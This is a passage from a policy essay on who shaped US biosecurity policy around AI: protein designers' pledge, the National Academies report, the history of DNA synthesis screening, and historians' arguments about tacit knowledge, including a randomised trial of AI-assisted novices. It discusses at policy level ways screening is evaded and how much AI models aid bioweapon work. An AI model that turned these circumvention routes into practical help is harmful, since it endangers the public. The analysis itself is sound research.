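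Leaving out data also hinders legitimate work, because vaccine designers need models that work well on viruses. Google DeepMind ran into a similar problem when it controlled access to AlphaFold 3 through its own servers. Vaccine researchers wanted to use the model against mpox, but restrictions on certain viral sequences blocked them for several weeks. The virologist Jason McLellan described the case to a committee of the US National Academies, which advise the government on science. A developer that hosts its model can at least correct such a mistake, as Google DeepMind did.

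A survey found safeguards on only 3% of biological tools. The field may be less careless than this suggests, since many biological tools have little potential for harm and don't need safeguards. But the figure also includes tools whose safeguards are easy to remove, so it can make the field look safer than it is. A better measure would be the share of the most dangerous tools whose safeguards have survived a serious test.

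In proposals published by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) soon after Executive Order 14110, Richard Moulange and Sophie Rose of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience found no public evidence that anyone had evaluated biological tools for dangerous capabilities. FAS's *Bio x AI* sets out their proposal for the government to run these evaluations itself. The programme would have cost $2 million to start and $2 million a year until 2030, plus $10 million a year for a secure testing site. Esvelt, Gopal and Jeyapragasan similarly asked NIST for guidelines specific to biological design tools, along with rigorous evaluation of AI models before release. Federal policy on testing has so far been closer to what Baker and Church wanted than to what these biosecurity specialists proposed.

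### The National Academies report

The designers came closest to an official policy role through the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), a study that Executive Order 14110 had directed the Department of Defense to commission. Stuart, who had recently helped write the designers' pledge, co-chaired the 12-member committee with the microbiologist Michael Imperiale. The National Academies disclosed her work on the pledge in her committee biography. Another member, Alexander Titus, had signed the pledge. Brian Hie, an Evo 2 developer who had also signed it, wrote the committee's background paper on biological AI models.

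The committee drew on others besides the protein designers. Its members included a Google DeepMind bioethicist, a Microsoft researcher, a co-author of a history of the Soviet biological weapons programme, and Gigi Gronvall. Of the 15 people the committee thanked for contributing to its first information-gathering meeting, only four had signed the pledge. The 15 included Baker, but also Dan Hendrycks, who has long warned of catastrophic risks from AI.

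The committee concluded in its summary that existing biological tools could design simple molecules such as toxins, which would probably cause only local harm, but that none could design a new virus from scratch. The committee knew of no data that could be used to train such a tool, and physically making a virus would remain difficult even with a good design.

The report's general statement about viruses soon became an unreliable guide to what the models can do. In September 2025, Hie's team reported that it had used versions of Evo to design working viruses that infect bacteria. The researchers started from a known virus, and their results don't show that a model could design one capable of causing a human pandemic.

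The committee had allowed for this kind of change. Its main recommendation on risk was an "if-then" strategy, in which the Department of Defense and the US AI Safety Institute would watch for new data and capabilities. If someone assembled data that could enable a dangerous capability, the government would start testing for that capability. Crossing a threshold would then lead to a risk assessment and measures to reduce the risk. *The "If-Then" Approach to AI Biosecurity* (2025), a post by a University of Virginia scholar, welcomed this as an alternative to blanket restrictions based on hypothetical risks.

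The "if-then" strategy suited developers because it imposed no immediate duties on them, but it could justify strict rules later. It depended on a government agency doing the monitoring, and without that it would place no new limits on developers.

The committee was more sceptical of guardrails in design tools and of tracking their users, which it thought might be impractical, and ineffective against sophisticated attackers. It called DNA synthesis a critical but imperfect chokepoint, since benchtop machines could let users bypass commercial suppliers. It also recommended that federal agencies fund more biological data and more powerful biological models.

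The committee's reasoning closely resembles that of the designers' pledge. Carter and colleagues had written that a computer-designed protein can't cause real-world harm until someone makes it, and the committee applied the same argument to AI-designed biological threats. Stuart worked on both texts, and the committee also cited Baker and Church's editorial. This is the best evidence that the designers influenced an official study, but others had made the same argument. In the FAS proposals, Tessa Alexanian had already used it to support controls on automated laboratories and noted that biosecurity organisations had recommended safeguards at the same stage.

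### Did officials use their advice?

The study had lost much of its official audience by the time it came out in March 2025. President Trump had revoked the executive order that called for it two months earlier, and the AI Safety Institute soon became CAISI. The Congressional Research Service mentions neither the report nor the designers' pledge in its November 2026 briefing on AI and biosecurity. Its examples of self-governance are the IGSC, OpenAI and Anthropic. If the pledge had persuaded Congress not to regulate biological models, the briefing would probably mention it, though congressional staff may have heard about it elsewhere.

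The same briefing describes a Senate bill, S. 4069, that would have NIST set standards for making biological datasets ready for AI. This is close to the National Academies' recommendations on data. But many biotechnology companies and researchers also want better data, so the similarity does not show that the committee inspired the bill.

Titus is a better example of how a designer's views could reach officials. Besides signing the pledge and serving on the committee, he gave a written statement to a Senate forum on AI in 2023 and sat on the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which Congress created. In June 2024, the commission's *Strengthening Gene Synthesis Security* proposed baseline security standards for gene synthesis companies that are based in the US or ship there. The proposal fits the pledge he had signed three months earlier, but biosecurity specialists had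 wanted such standards for years. His membership therefore shows that he had access and that his views matched the proposal, not that he shaped it. In The Connected Ideas Project, Titus wrote of the National Academies study that the truth about AI and biology was "neither so dire nor so utopian".

### Interest, principle and disagreement

Academic laboratories rarely have lobbyists, and the pledge suggests how they managed without them. Policy consultants, an ethicist and people from funding organisations helped draft it. Their help gave the designers a public position that they might never have had time to write themselves, but it also makes it harder to tell whose position it was. The designers had a voice, though they were not running a campaign of their own.

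The designers also had reasons for defending openness that were unrelated to avoiding regulation. AlphaFold was trained on about 200,000 protein structures that scientists had put in a public database. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the Institute for Protein Design used computational methods to create the vaccine SKYCovione. Baker and Church wanted funders and publishers to discourage the use of biosecurity as an excuse for keeping methods secret. They may also have had a commercial or professional interest in open science, but that is compatible with believing in it.

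The signatories accepted limits on openness where a model had serious, unresolved risks, but insisted that nobody should overstate a risk to justify secrecy. But the scientists best able to judge a model's risks are often the ones who want to publish it, and the pledge has no rule for who should decide when they disagree with outsiders.

Researchers in the field disagree about how much oversight they need. Oliver Crook, a machine learning researcher at Oxford who works on proteins, wrote in the FAS proposals that these tools had little to no oversight and needed stronger guardrails. His plan, which he called self-governance, went well beyond the pledge. Developers would complete a checklist at each stage of a project, a committee at their institution would review it, and funders would see the result. The US National Institutes of Health would lead the effort. To limit paperwork, only models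 covered by the executive order or by existing rules on dangerous research would need review.

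## The case that biosecurity specialists and gene synthesis companies shaped the policy before AI

When protein designers promised to buy DNA only from suppliers that screen, some suppliers had already been screening for about twenty years. After the anthrax letters of 2001, Blue Heron Biotech, an American gene synthesis company, began testing software that compared its orders with the genomes of dangerous pathogens. Over the next two decades, biosecurity specialists and companies worked out which sequences to look for, how to check a customer and what to do about a suspicious order. If they had largely settled these questions before AI attracted politicians' attention, the AI-era texts adopted an existing policy and mainly added pressure to comply.

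HHS published a draft of its revised screening guidance in April 2022, seven months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The draft already covered RNA, short strands, sequences from unregulated organisms and benchtop synthesisers, so officials must have had reasons other than chatbots for including them.

### Who proposed screening and who adopted it

In 2004 George Church circulated one of the first proposals to screen every order for synthetic DNA. Suppliers would check orders against select agents, the pathogens and toxins that the US government regulates as potentially severe threats to public health. Church also wanted licences for synthesis machines and their chemicals, and a clearinghouse that would investigate matches, look for related orders at other suppliers and alert the police. The federal National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) listed him among the speakers at a 2005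 meeting, a year before it recommended common screening standards.

Screening became normal practice, but HHS left the licences Church proposed out of its guidance. The 2025 AI Action Plan's call for suppliers to share data about malicious customers also has a precedent in the clearinghouse he proposed.

More immediately, the companies feared that an ordinary order might make them accomplices to a serious felony, as Epstein and colleagues explain. In December 2004, Congress had made it a crime to synthesise the smallpox virus without authorisation, with a minimum sentence of 25 years. The law covered any virus with at least 85% of the smallpox gene sequence, which arguably included the harmless virus in the smallpox vaccine.

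In the summer of 2006, Blue Heron and six other companies formed the International Consortium for Polynucleotide Synthesis. They wanted to make misuse harder and to lobby for sensible, clearly defined regulation before an accident or attack led to worse rules. They worked with the FBI on a procedure for reporting suspicious orders. The consortium depended on volunteers and eventually became inactive.

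That December, NSABB recommended mandatory common standards for screening, record-keeping and customer checks. It also wanted Congress to repeal the smallpox provision, as did the companies. Officials from several agencies began work on a response in June 2007 and chose voluntary guidance.

In October 2007, researchers from the J. Craig Venter Institute, MIT and a Washington think tank published *Synthetic Genomics: Options for Governance*, which considered rules for DNA suppliers, owners of benchtop DNA synthesizers, and users and their institutions. The options included making suppliers use approved screening software and having institutions vouch for people who order DNA, but the report recommended none of them. Policymakers were still debating the same options almost twenty years later. This supports the claim that specialists had defined the policy early, though Epstein co-wrote the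 report.

### The standards war of 2009

The companies also disagreed about how careful screening should be. Five German firms had formed a rival group, the International Association Synthetic Biology. Under its draft code, software would compare each order with GenBank, a public database of DNA sequences, and a human expert would decide what the closest match was. If the match was worrying, the supplier would investigate the customer before making the DNA. Expert review was expensive, and the price of DNA was falling.

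In the summer of 2009, two of the largest manufacturers, GeneArt and DNA2.0, proposed to check orders automatically against a list of worrying sequences, with no human review. This would have been faster and cheaper but less thorough. Critics said that many firms already had better methods, and the journal *Nature* called the dispute a "standards war". By September the two companies had withdrawn their plan.

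On 19 November, before the government had published any guidance, the same two companies joined Blue Heron, GenScript and Integrated DNA Technologies in founding the IGSC. They settled on the more careful approach, with a protocol very similar to the German group's code. Members would screen every order and keep records for eight years. An expert would review possible pathogen or toxin sequences, then accept the order, reject it or ask for more checks on the customer.

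HHS released its draft eight days later, and the IGSC called it largely consistent with its own protocol. In the final version, *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers of Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA* (2010), HHS wrote that it had developed the guidance "in light of providers' existing protocols". This is unusually direct evidence of the companies' influence, because the government acknowledged taking their practice into account.

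The companies, however, credit the government. Gammack, the chief executive of Ansa Biotechnologies, writes that the IGSC based its common protocol on federal guidance, and the IGSC has described its protocol as a response to the 2010 guidance. The dates make this doubtful for the first version, though later versions did follow federal guidance. But the companies may have known what officials were planning, since the government's working group started more than two years before the IGSC. Each side probably influenced the other.

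### What HHS accepted and refused in 2010

HHS received 22 responses to its draft, plus the report of the January 2010 meeting that the American Association for the Advancement of Science had organised. Some commenters wanted to raise the minimum order length for screening from 200 base pairs (units of double-stranded DNA) to 1,000. More of them said that 200 had no scientific basis and that most suppliers already screened every order of double-stranded DNA. HHS accepted both points and agreed to drop the minimum.

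HHS also removed unusually large or repeated orders from its list of warning signs, after customers and suppliers said such orders were normal. And it addressed the guidance to all suppliers of synthetic double-stranded DNA, not just commercial ones. Each time, officials moved the text toward what commenters had asked for and gave the commenters' reasons, though they may have had unpublished ones too.

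These concessions required little of the large suppliers. If most of them already screened every order, removing the minimum did little to change their behaviour. Deleting the warning about large orders saved them work.

HHS refused the requests that would have made screening much broader. It left out oligonucleotides, which are short single strands, because double-stranded DNA was an easier starting point for making dangerous agents and because screening would have been a significant burden for oligonucleotide suppliers. It also refused to extend the sequences of concern beyond those unique to regulated pathogens and toxins. HHS acknowledged commenters' point that other sequences could be dangerous, but said that nobody knew enough about what makes a pathogen harmful to write clear criteria that every supplier could apply consistently.

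Commenters also criticised the "best match" method, in which the supplier looks only at the known sequence closest to the order. Some wanted human experts to examine every sequence above a certain level of similarity. HHS kept best match, again because it saw no consistent way to decide which results mattered, but let suppliers use methods they considered as good or better. According to Epstein and colleagues, some people in the industry thought the final guidance set a lower standard than companies had already adopted. This suggests that the industry did not simply weaken the rules, since at least some of its members wanted a higher standard than the government would recommend.

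The Biotechnology Industry Organization (BIO), a trade association with more than 1,200 members, represented both makers and buyers of DNA, but HHS granted none of its requests. BIO generally supported the draft. It asked for two more months of public comment, a central source for the official lists, and clearer treatment of customers with legitimate reasons for unusual labelling. It also doubted that checking for large orders would catch much, but saw no harm in it. HHS removed large orders from its list of warning signs because other commenters had asked it to.

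BIO said that including suppliers of short strands would probably be "prohibitively complex", but it also questioned whether the draft had good enough reasons for leaving them out. HHS's decision therefore matched BIO's practical concern but not its doubts about security.

### The 2020 comments and the 2023 revision

In 2015, the J. Craig Venter Institute (JCVI) reviewed the guidance's first five years and found that most suppliers followed it voluntarily. The IGSC went beyond the guidance. In its 2017 protocol, members agreed to use a shared database that included pathogens on other countries' lists. In May 2020, the group added a recommendation to screen pools of oligonucleotides.

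The government was slower. The White House science office started a review in 2018, the year Canadian researchers published their synthesis of horsepox, a relative of smallpox. The review stalled, and HHS restarted it in August 2020 with a notice in the Federal Register (2020) that asked whether and how to change the guidance. Officials cited the rapid advance of DNA synthesis and synthetic biology as their reason.

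The table tracks five requests through the two rounds of comments. Its sources are HHS's explanation of the 2010 text and Epstein and colleagues' summary of what came later.

| Request | HHS's answer in 2010 | Comments in 2020 | HHS's guidance in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the length that triggers screening | Accepted for orders, though suppliers only had to detect sequences of concern of at least 200 base pairs | Broad support for detecting sequences of 40–50 base pairs | Lowers the figure to 50 |
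| Include short single strands | Refused | Broad support | Covers single-stranded DNA and RNA of at least 50 units |
| Look beyond regulated pathogens and toxins | Refused | General support, with concerns about how to define the sequences | Includes harmful sequences from unregulated organisms |
| Create a database of sequences of concern | Refused | Commenters ask the government for one, partly to reduce costs | Encourages industry and others to keep developing one |
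| Apply the guidance more widely | Accepted for non-commercial suppliers | Broad support for including others who handle synthetic DNA | Adds research institutions, users, resellers and makers of benchtop machines |

By 2023, HHS had adopted most of the positions it rejected in 2010. The people who argued for them made their requests before HHS changed its position, so they could have influenced it. But HHS had asked in 2020 whether to cover more than regulated pathogens and double-stranded DNA, so officials were already considering these changes before the comments arrived. The comments may have reassured them more than persuaded them. Better technology also played a part, although HHS conceded in 2023 that a complete database of dangerous sequences might still not exist.

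A smaller change in HHS's wording may have come from the industry. In 2017, IGSC members promised to supply DNA from regulated pathogens only to "bona fide" laboratories and institutions. Epstein and colleagues note that HHS used the same term in 2023 for customers who order sequences of concern. But "bona fide research" also appears in the federal law on biological weapons, and a two-word match is too short to show where HHS got the term.

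Specialists and companies had therefore largely settled the content of screening before AI, but they had not given it legal force. The final guidance that HHS published on 13 October 2023 was still voluntary. Seventeen days later, President Biden ordered agencies to require screening as a condition of research funding, an idea that specialists had promoted since 2006 without persuading the federal government. Their technical work made such a requirement practical, but it doesn't explain why the government finally adopted one.

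The definition of a sequence of concern was also unfinished, and several commenters on the 2022 draft found it ambiguous. The April 2024 version of the White House framework required suppliers to look for any sequence unique to a regulated pathogen or toxin. After stakeholders objected, the September version covered only genes known to contribute to harm. That change came after the executive order, so specialists were still influencing the details once AI was on the agenda.

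### What the companies want

Companies that screen orders have higher costs than companies that don't, and the difference matters more as DNA gets cheaper. Rose, Alexanian and colleagues (2024), in *Practical Questions for Securing Nucleic Acid Synthesis*, note that the price of gene synthesis had fallen by more than 90% in nearly two decades, while experts still had to assess flagged orders by hand. If screening added $5 to the average cost of an order, for example, that would be 5% of a $100 order but 25% of a $20 order, so a supplier that skips screening can undercut its rivals by a larger percentage when prices are low. One of the paper's authors worked at Twist Bioscience, a supplier with a direct interest in the problem.

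A legal requirement would remove this advantage if the government enforced it. Gammack says that IGSC members depend on an honour system and one careless supplier can undermine everyone else's work. He wants audits and penalties as well as a duty to screen. Audits and penalties could be uncomfortable for the IGSC's own members, because the group audited their screening only when they joined, according to Rose and colleagues. He is therefore asking for more than government endorsement of what the companies already do.

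He also wants one federal standard, because differing state laws would be hard to administer and easy to avoid. The Maryland Tech Council made a similar argument in 2021 to oppose a state screening bill. A preference for federal rules can therefore be a reason to support regulation or, at least until Congress acts, to block it.

Companies also want the government to do some of the work. In 2020, commenters asked it for a database of dangerous sequences, lists of approved and banned customers, and training for biosecurity staff. Gammack wants objective standards for deciding who has a legitimate reason to order a sequence of concern. Such standards would make screening more consistent and help a supplier defend its decision if a customer it had approved later caused harm. Legal protection has been one of the industry's concerns since the smallpox law of 2004.

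Hopkins and Ishan Mehta report that Twist and Ginkgo Bioworks endorsed bills in line with the 2024 framework, and they call such industry support for regulation relatively rare. The endorsements probably made the bills easier for politicians to back. But they show only that the companies agreed with the bills, and Congress has not passed a screening mandate.

### Would the rules protect large suppliers?

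Companies that already screen would have to change least under a mandate. Mehta and Hopkins warn that large suppliers can bear compliance costs more easily, so rules could entrench them and keep out smaller competitors. A start-up might have to hire specialists and buy screening software before it had sold much DNA, while a large supplier could spread the same costs over many more orders.

The history gives only limited support to the suspicion that large manufacturers used regulation to exclude competitors. In 2009, two of the largest wanted the cheaper form of screening, whereas companies trying to burden small rivals would be expected to want the more expensive one. Their incentives may have changed now that they have paid for more thorough systems. To confirm the suspicion, one would need evidence that they had asked for requirements that added cost but little security.

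Mehta and Hopkins want the government to help build a market for outside screening services, so that small suppliers could buy screening instead of developing their own. They suggest tax incentives for screening companies, certification backed by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and public standards that any company could follow. They compare this with drug testing, where strict federal standards created demand for independent laboratories. But they oppose requiring outside screening before there are enough providers and reliable ways to test them.

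This should help with the problem of small suppliers, but it would also create another industry with an interest in the rules. A company that sells screening software would gain from a broad mandate, and might gain more from standards that suited its own product. Free tools reduce that danger. SecureDNA, which began at MIT in 2019, offers one that keeps both the supplier's order and the list of dangerous sequences encrypted.

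### The specialists' organisations

The Common Mechanism, another free tool, is the shared screening method that NTI and the World Economic Forum called for in 2020. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS) launched in 2024 and developed it as open-source software. IBBIS is based in Geneva, so other countries may accept its tool more readily than one from a US agency.

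The Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC), an American non-profit, was directly involved in developing US screening standards. Executive Order 14110 told NIST to work with industry on screening, and NIST funded EBRC to organize the discussions. In six online workshops between April and August 2024 and a two-day meeting in September, suppliers, software developers, researchers, officials and biosecurity specialists discussed how to detect dangerous sequences, verify customers and show that a supplier followed the framework.

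EBRC's *Strengthening a Safe and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Ecosystem* (2025) lists the 12 members of the project's planning committee. Five came from HHS and NIST. James Diggans of Twist was the only member from a DNA supplier, and another member worked for Aclid, which makes screening software. The committee also included the policy consultant Sarah Carter, who had co-written the J. Craig Venter Institute's review nine years earlier. One of the HHS members was apparently the same Matthew Sharkey who later co-wrote the history with Epstein, so that account may reflect an official's view as well as a specialist's.

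NIST consulted the workshop participants and IGSC members while drafting a guide to the evidence suppliers could use to show that they met the framework's requirements. This gave the companies a chance to help decide how the government would judge them. They also knew what was practical, and leaving them out could have produced a standard that nobody could apply. EBRC recommended that a trusted third party test suppliers' screening, which would limit the suppliers' ability to assess themselves. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before NIST had issued its final standards, so the workshops had little time to affect policy under it.

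The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security helped carry out the 2024 framework. It ran a website that explained the framework and listed the suppliers that said they complied, so that federally funded researchers could find one. EBRC called a public list of this kind critical. However, keeping the list is not evidence that the center influenced the framework's text.

Several of these organisations also depend on philanthropic money, but Church's proposal, the first industry consortium and the dispute over standards came before the recent large grants.

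### Specialists who resisted stricter rules

Specialists did not always want more regulation. Gigi Gronvall of the Johns Hopkins center welcomed the 2010 guidance as cheap, adaptable and easy for other countries to copy, and urged policymakers to resist calls for stricter oversight. She thought a database of dangerous sequences would be expensive and fall behind the science. A National Academies study that year had concluded that scientists could not yet predict from a sequence alone whether an organism would cause disease. By 2021, Gronvall was testifying in support of Maryland's bill to make screening compulsory.

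Jonathan Tucker, a specialist on biological and chemical weapons, also preferred industry self-regulation with targeted government support. In his 2010 article *Double-Edged DNA*, in Issues in Science and Technology, he described an industry of about 50 companies that made gene-length DNA. Voluntary rules made more sense in a market that small, though a buyer still needed to find only one company that didn't follow them.

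Specialists and companies have also disagreed about whether voluntary screening works. In May 2024, Kevin Esvelt and two colleagues reported that 36 of 38 suppliers had been willing to provide disguised pieces of the 1918 influenza virus. The IGSC, to which 12 of the tested suppliers belonged, called the study misleading because the suppliers knew that the orders came from well-known MIT laboratories and had screened them correctly. If so, the test shows how much screening depends on a supplier's judgement of the customer, but leaves open whether a stranger would have received the DNA. Around the same time, two other researchers interviewed 18 companies and found that their screening methods still varied, which the researchers blamed on the lack of standardised oversight.

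## The case that scholars of past weapons programmes were left out

While people who argue about screening want to keep dangerous DNA from the wrong customers, a smaller group of scholars who study past weapons programmes asks how much those customers could do with it. They conclude that states and terrorist groups with money, trained scientists and years to work rarely failed for lack of information. If that still holds, a chatbot that supplies information adds less danger than politicians have been told.

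The best known of these scholars are Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University, who wrote *Barriers to Bioweapons*, and Kathleen Vogel of Arizona State University, who wrote *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2013). According to Vogel's CV, the two co-wrote a 2003 report on a former Soviet weapons plant, and Vogel later ran an oral history of Soviet and American weapons scientists. Oral histories provide firsthand evidence that is hard to get any other way, though former weapons scientists may have reasons to stress how difficult their jobs were.

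### Why instructions were not enough

A Russian institute had designed an anthrax weapon and sent detailed instructions and samples to the plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, but the plant still took five years to produce the weapon, as Ben Ouagrham-Gormley recounts in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*. The staff could not fill the gaps in their knowledge until a team from the institute came to work with them. Adapting the process to the new site took three more years, and the finished weapon differed from the original. The facility that made the Soviet smallpox weapon also needed on-site help from the weapon's designers.

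She attributes the delay to missing tacit knowledge, which she thinks most analysts define too narrowly, as a set of laboratory tips that someone could write down. Some of it is personal skill that people don't know they have, so they can pass it on only by working next to someone for a long time. A team also knows things that no single member fully knows, and much of that disappears when the team breaks up. Other knowledge lies in an organisation's habits and how it divides work. Most secret programmes start with little relevant expertise and then organise themselves to avoid detection, which makes it harder for their members to learn from each other.

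Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult, is the usual example from outside government. It had money and trained scientists, but its biological attacks failed, and it killed people with a chemical agent instead. The 2012 study led by Richard Danzig found that the cult's strict hierarchy made it easy to start weapons projects but distorted how members developed and judged them. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley adds that the threat of discovery alone disrupted the Soviet, Iraqi and Aum programmes. A programme could stop work, move its equipment or destroy documents because of an approaching inspection or police activity.

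This history is a limited guide to the future. There are few cases, and the Soviet Union did eventually get its weapons, so for a rich state the barriers meant delay more than failure. The state programmes also aimed to produce weapons for military use, so their difficulties with production and delivery may be less relevant to a pathogen that spreads from person to person, which many biosecurity specialists worry about most.

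### What the scholars say about AI

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley discussed AI in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*. George Mason University (2024) summarised her view that AI does not overcome the knowledge barrier, because new tools need new expertise to solve the problems they create. In her later essay she notes that analysts since the 1980s have predicted that each new technology, including DNA synthesis and the gene-editing tool CRISPR, would overcome this barrier. She also objects that they usually ask only whether AI could help a lone actor or small group design an agent. Turning an agent into a weapon takes further stages, each of which needs different skills and brings new chances of failure.

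Vogel is less dismissive in *AI and bio-threat assessments*, accepting that AI can be a concern for weapons development but calling that possibility distant. An article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* points out that theory has rarely led to a working biological weapon, and that no deliberate use of disease has had a major impact on a conflict.

The most direct reply came from RAND, where Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that safety assessments which rely on tacit knowledge may create a false sense of security. Their main example is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. The case is good evidence that a determined individual can master difficult chemistry, but weaker evidence about biology, where living material can die or become contaminated at any stage.

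A better reply is that AI can now do some of a mentor's job. A chatbot can answer follow-up questions, look at a photograph of a failed experiment and suggest what went wrong. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley answers that a beginner can't tell good advice from bad, and that even perfect instructions don't give anyone laboratory skills or the judgement to adapt a method to local conditions. Experts can judge the advice better but still have to test it in the laboratory.

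The first part of her answer will weaken if models make fewer mistakes. Her point about skill should last longer, although a model given the user's own results may also be able to help with local conditions. Her point about teams is the hardest for an AI company to answer, because coaching one person doesn't reproduce what a group learned by working together. That point matters less if one person could do serious harm without a team, which the two sides disagree about.

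### The virology tests

Much of the alarm about coaching comes from written tests of practical virology. Jasper Götting and colleagues released one, the Virology Capabilities Test, in April 2025. OpenAI's o3 outscored most expert virologists on it, and a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 later outscored them all.

These impressive results count against the idea that models know only what is in textbooks. But experts wrote the questions in technical language, so the test measures how well a model answers someone who already knows what to ask. A novice may leave out an important detail or fail to notice a wrong answer.

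### The laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that tested what novices could do in practice. The trial ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025, and gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt five tasks. Together the tasks simulated the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence, though the researchers used a virus that doesn't cause disease.

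Half the participants could use the internet but no language models. The others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Nobody taught either group the techniques. Participants received only a goal for each task and had to find a method and choose their own materials. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group had produced them.

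The main outcome was whether participants completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them, compared with five of the 76 without. Both the researchers and the people they asked for forecasts had expected AI to more than double the success rate.

| Share completing the three central tasks | Internet only | With language models |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
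| Forecast by subject experts and experienced forecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The models available included o3, which had outperformed most of the virologists. The models often gave participants incorrect sequences and materials. Between the second week and the last, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

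So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. The researchers later combined all five tasks in one statistical model, which estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have slightly reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it. People with AI also got further before giving up or running out of time, and were ahead at 21 of 22 recorded steps.

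The trial supports the scholars' conclusion better than it supports their explanation. Growing cells without contaminating them is a craft that people traditionally learn from a mentor, and the researchers expected novices to find it hard. Yet 55.3% of the internet-only group succeeded, against 68.8% of those with AI, a difference that was not quite statistically significant. Participants had much more trouble assembling DNA, a task that depends partly on analysing sequences and looks more like information work. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, so video may replace some of what people used to learn by watching a colleague.

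Ben Ouagrham-Gormley could fairly answer that this was a test of individual skill. The researchers supplied a working laboratory and did not ask participants to combine the tasks into one project or build an organisation. They warn against concluding that participants could have set up a laboratory or completed a whole project alone.

They also warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate. The models date from mid-2025, and GPT-5 arrived only two weeks before the study ended. Participants had just four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. People more used to working with AI might get more from today's models, especially if the models can also operate laboratory software.

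The Frontier Model Forum, Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation paid for the trial. A reassuring result would benefit the Forum's member companies, while an alarming one would help Sentinel argue for compulsory screening. Each funder had a representative on the advisory board, and funders commented on the design but had no authority over it. Several AI companies also helped with design and operations. The researchers registered the main outcome before participants started, which made it hard for any funder to change the question after seeing the results.

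### Were the scholars heard?

Vogel also sat on the trial's advisory board, which advised on the design and approved publication, so one of the field's best-known sceptics had a role in its largest laboratory study. The paper does not cite Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, and its passage on hands-on skill cites a 2025 essay by Anson Ho and Arden Berg. Counting only citations would make these scholars look more excluded than they were.

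Vogel had considerable access in other ways. Her CV lists two grants of about $355,000 each for work on chemical and biological weapons from Good Ventures, the foundation behind much of Open Philanthropy's giving. She also co-wrote a January 2025 report for Open Philanthropy on apocalyptic groups and biological weapons. The grants and the report count against the suspicion that the philanthropic network paid only people who shared its fears. She spoke to a US Army intelligence centre about tacit knowledge in 2014 and to the National Counterterrorism Center about assessing biological threats in 2018, well before the current debate about AI. From 2023 to 2025 she chaired a World Health Organization working group on research that people could misuse.

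Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also had a platform. She contributed to *Disincentivizing Bioweapons*, by Bertherat, Krasny and colleagues, which was published by NTI, a leading advocate of screening. But neither scholar testified at the July 2023 Senate hearing, where Amodei accepted that the knowledge barrier existed and warned that AI might soon remove it.

Official and semi-official texts often treat the argument the same way. MITRE (2024), a non-profit that does research for the US government, called tacit knowledge critical and expected the lack of it to hinder most users of AI-enabled biotechnology. The International AI Safety Report 2026 cites practical barriers to making weapons as a reason the real risk is uncertain, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. The National Academies committee, which included a historian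 of the Soviet programme, also stressed how hard it is to make a virus. But protein designers on and around the committee had their own reasons for stressing that step, so the committee's emphasis is evidence more of agreement with the scholars than of their influence.

The Department of Homeland Security put less weight on the barriers in its 2024 report to the president on AI and weapons of mass destruction. Defense One's *DHS details how AI could amplify biological, chemical threats* (2024) says the report described access to laboratories as a hurdle, but warned that remotely operated laboratories could help people get around it. Access to a laboratory is different from knowing how to work in one. Mary Ellen Callahan, who led the office responsible, said in GZERO's *How the Department of Homeland Security's WMD office sees the AI threat* that AI would "lower barriers to entry for all actors".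 The report recommended guidance on keeping sensitive data out of chatbots' training material and on releasing biological AI models.

The 2026 open letter on screening also accepts the scholars' account of the past. A passage quoted in The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* refers to "knowledge barriers which have historically prevented bad actors" from getting biological weapons, and warns of a real possibility that AI will erode them. The signatories and the scholars therefore disagree mainly about what happens next. Brent and McKelvey complain that safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge, while Ben Ouagrham-Gormley complains that they neglect it. They may have different assessments in mind, but RAND is unlikely to have published a rebuttal of the tacit-knowledge argument if nobody was using it.

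The scholars' policy advice has had less success. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley doesn't want regulation to be governments' first response to a new technology. She wants the National Academies or the National Institutes of Health to study what working scientists can and can't do with AI, and any rules to be based on the results. She also wants more help for countries with weak export controls, because a secret programme forced to buy mismatched equipment from many sources will lose time making it work together. None of this is prominent in the main AI biosecurity texts, which rely on screening, funding conditions and duties on developers.

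That may be because officials heard the scholars and disagreed with them. An official could believe a biological attack is very difficult and still want DNA suppliers to screen orders, since screening is fairly cheap and an attack could be catastrophic. The scholars' argument is a stronger objection to costly restrictions on AI models, because the benefits of those restrictions depend more on how much the models help an attacker.

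Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's remaining proposal is to add on-site inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans these weapons, because even the threat of an inspection can disrupt a secret programme. President Trump has called for a verification system for the treaty that relies on AI. Vogel thinks AI could help search scientific papers, purchase records and satellite images for signs of illicit work. She doubts it could judge a programme's tacit knowledge or intentions, which inspectors would also need to understand.

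## The case that scientists outside the US and Europe were left out

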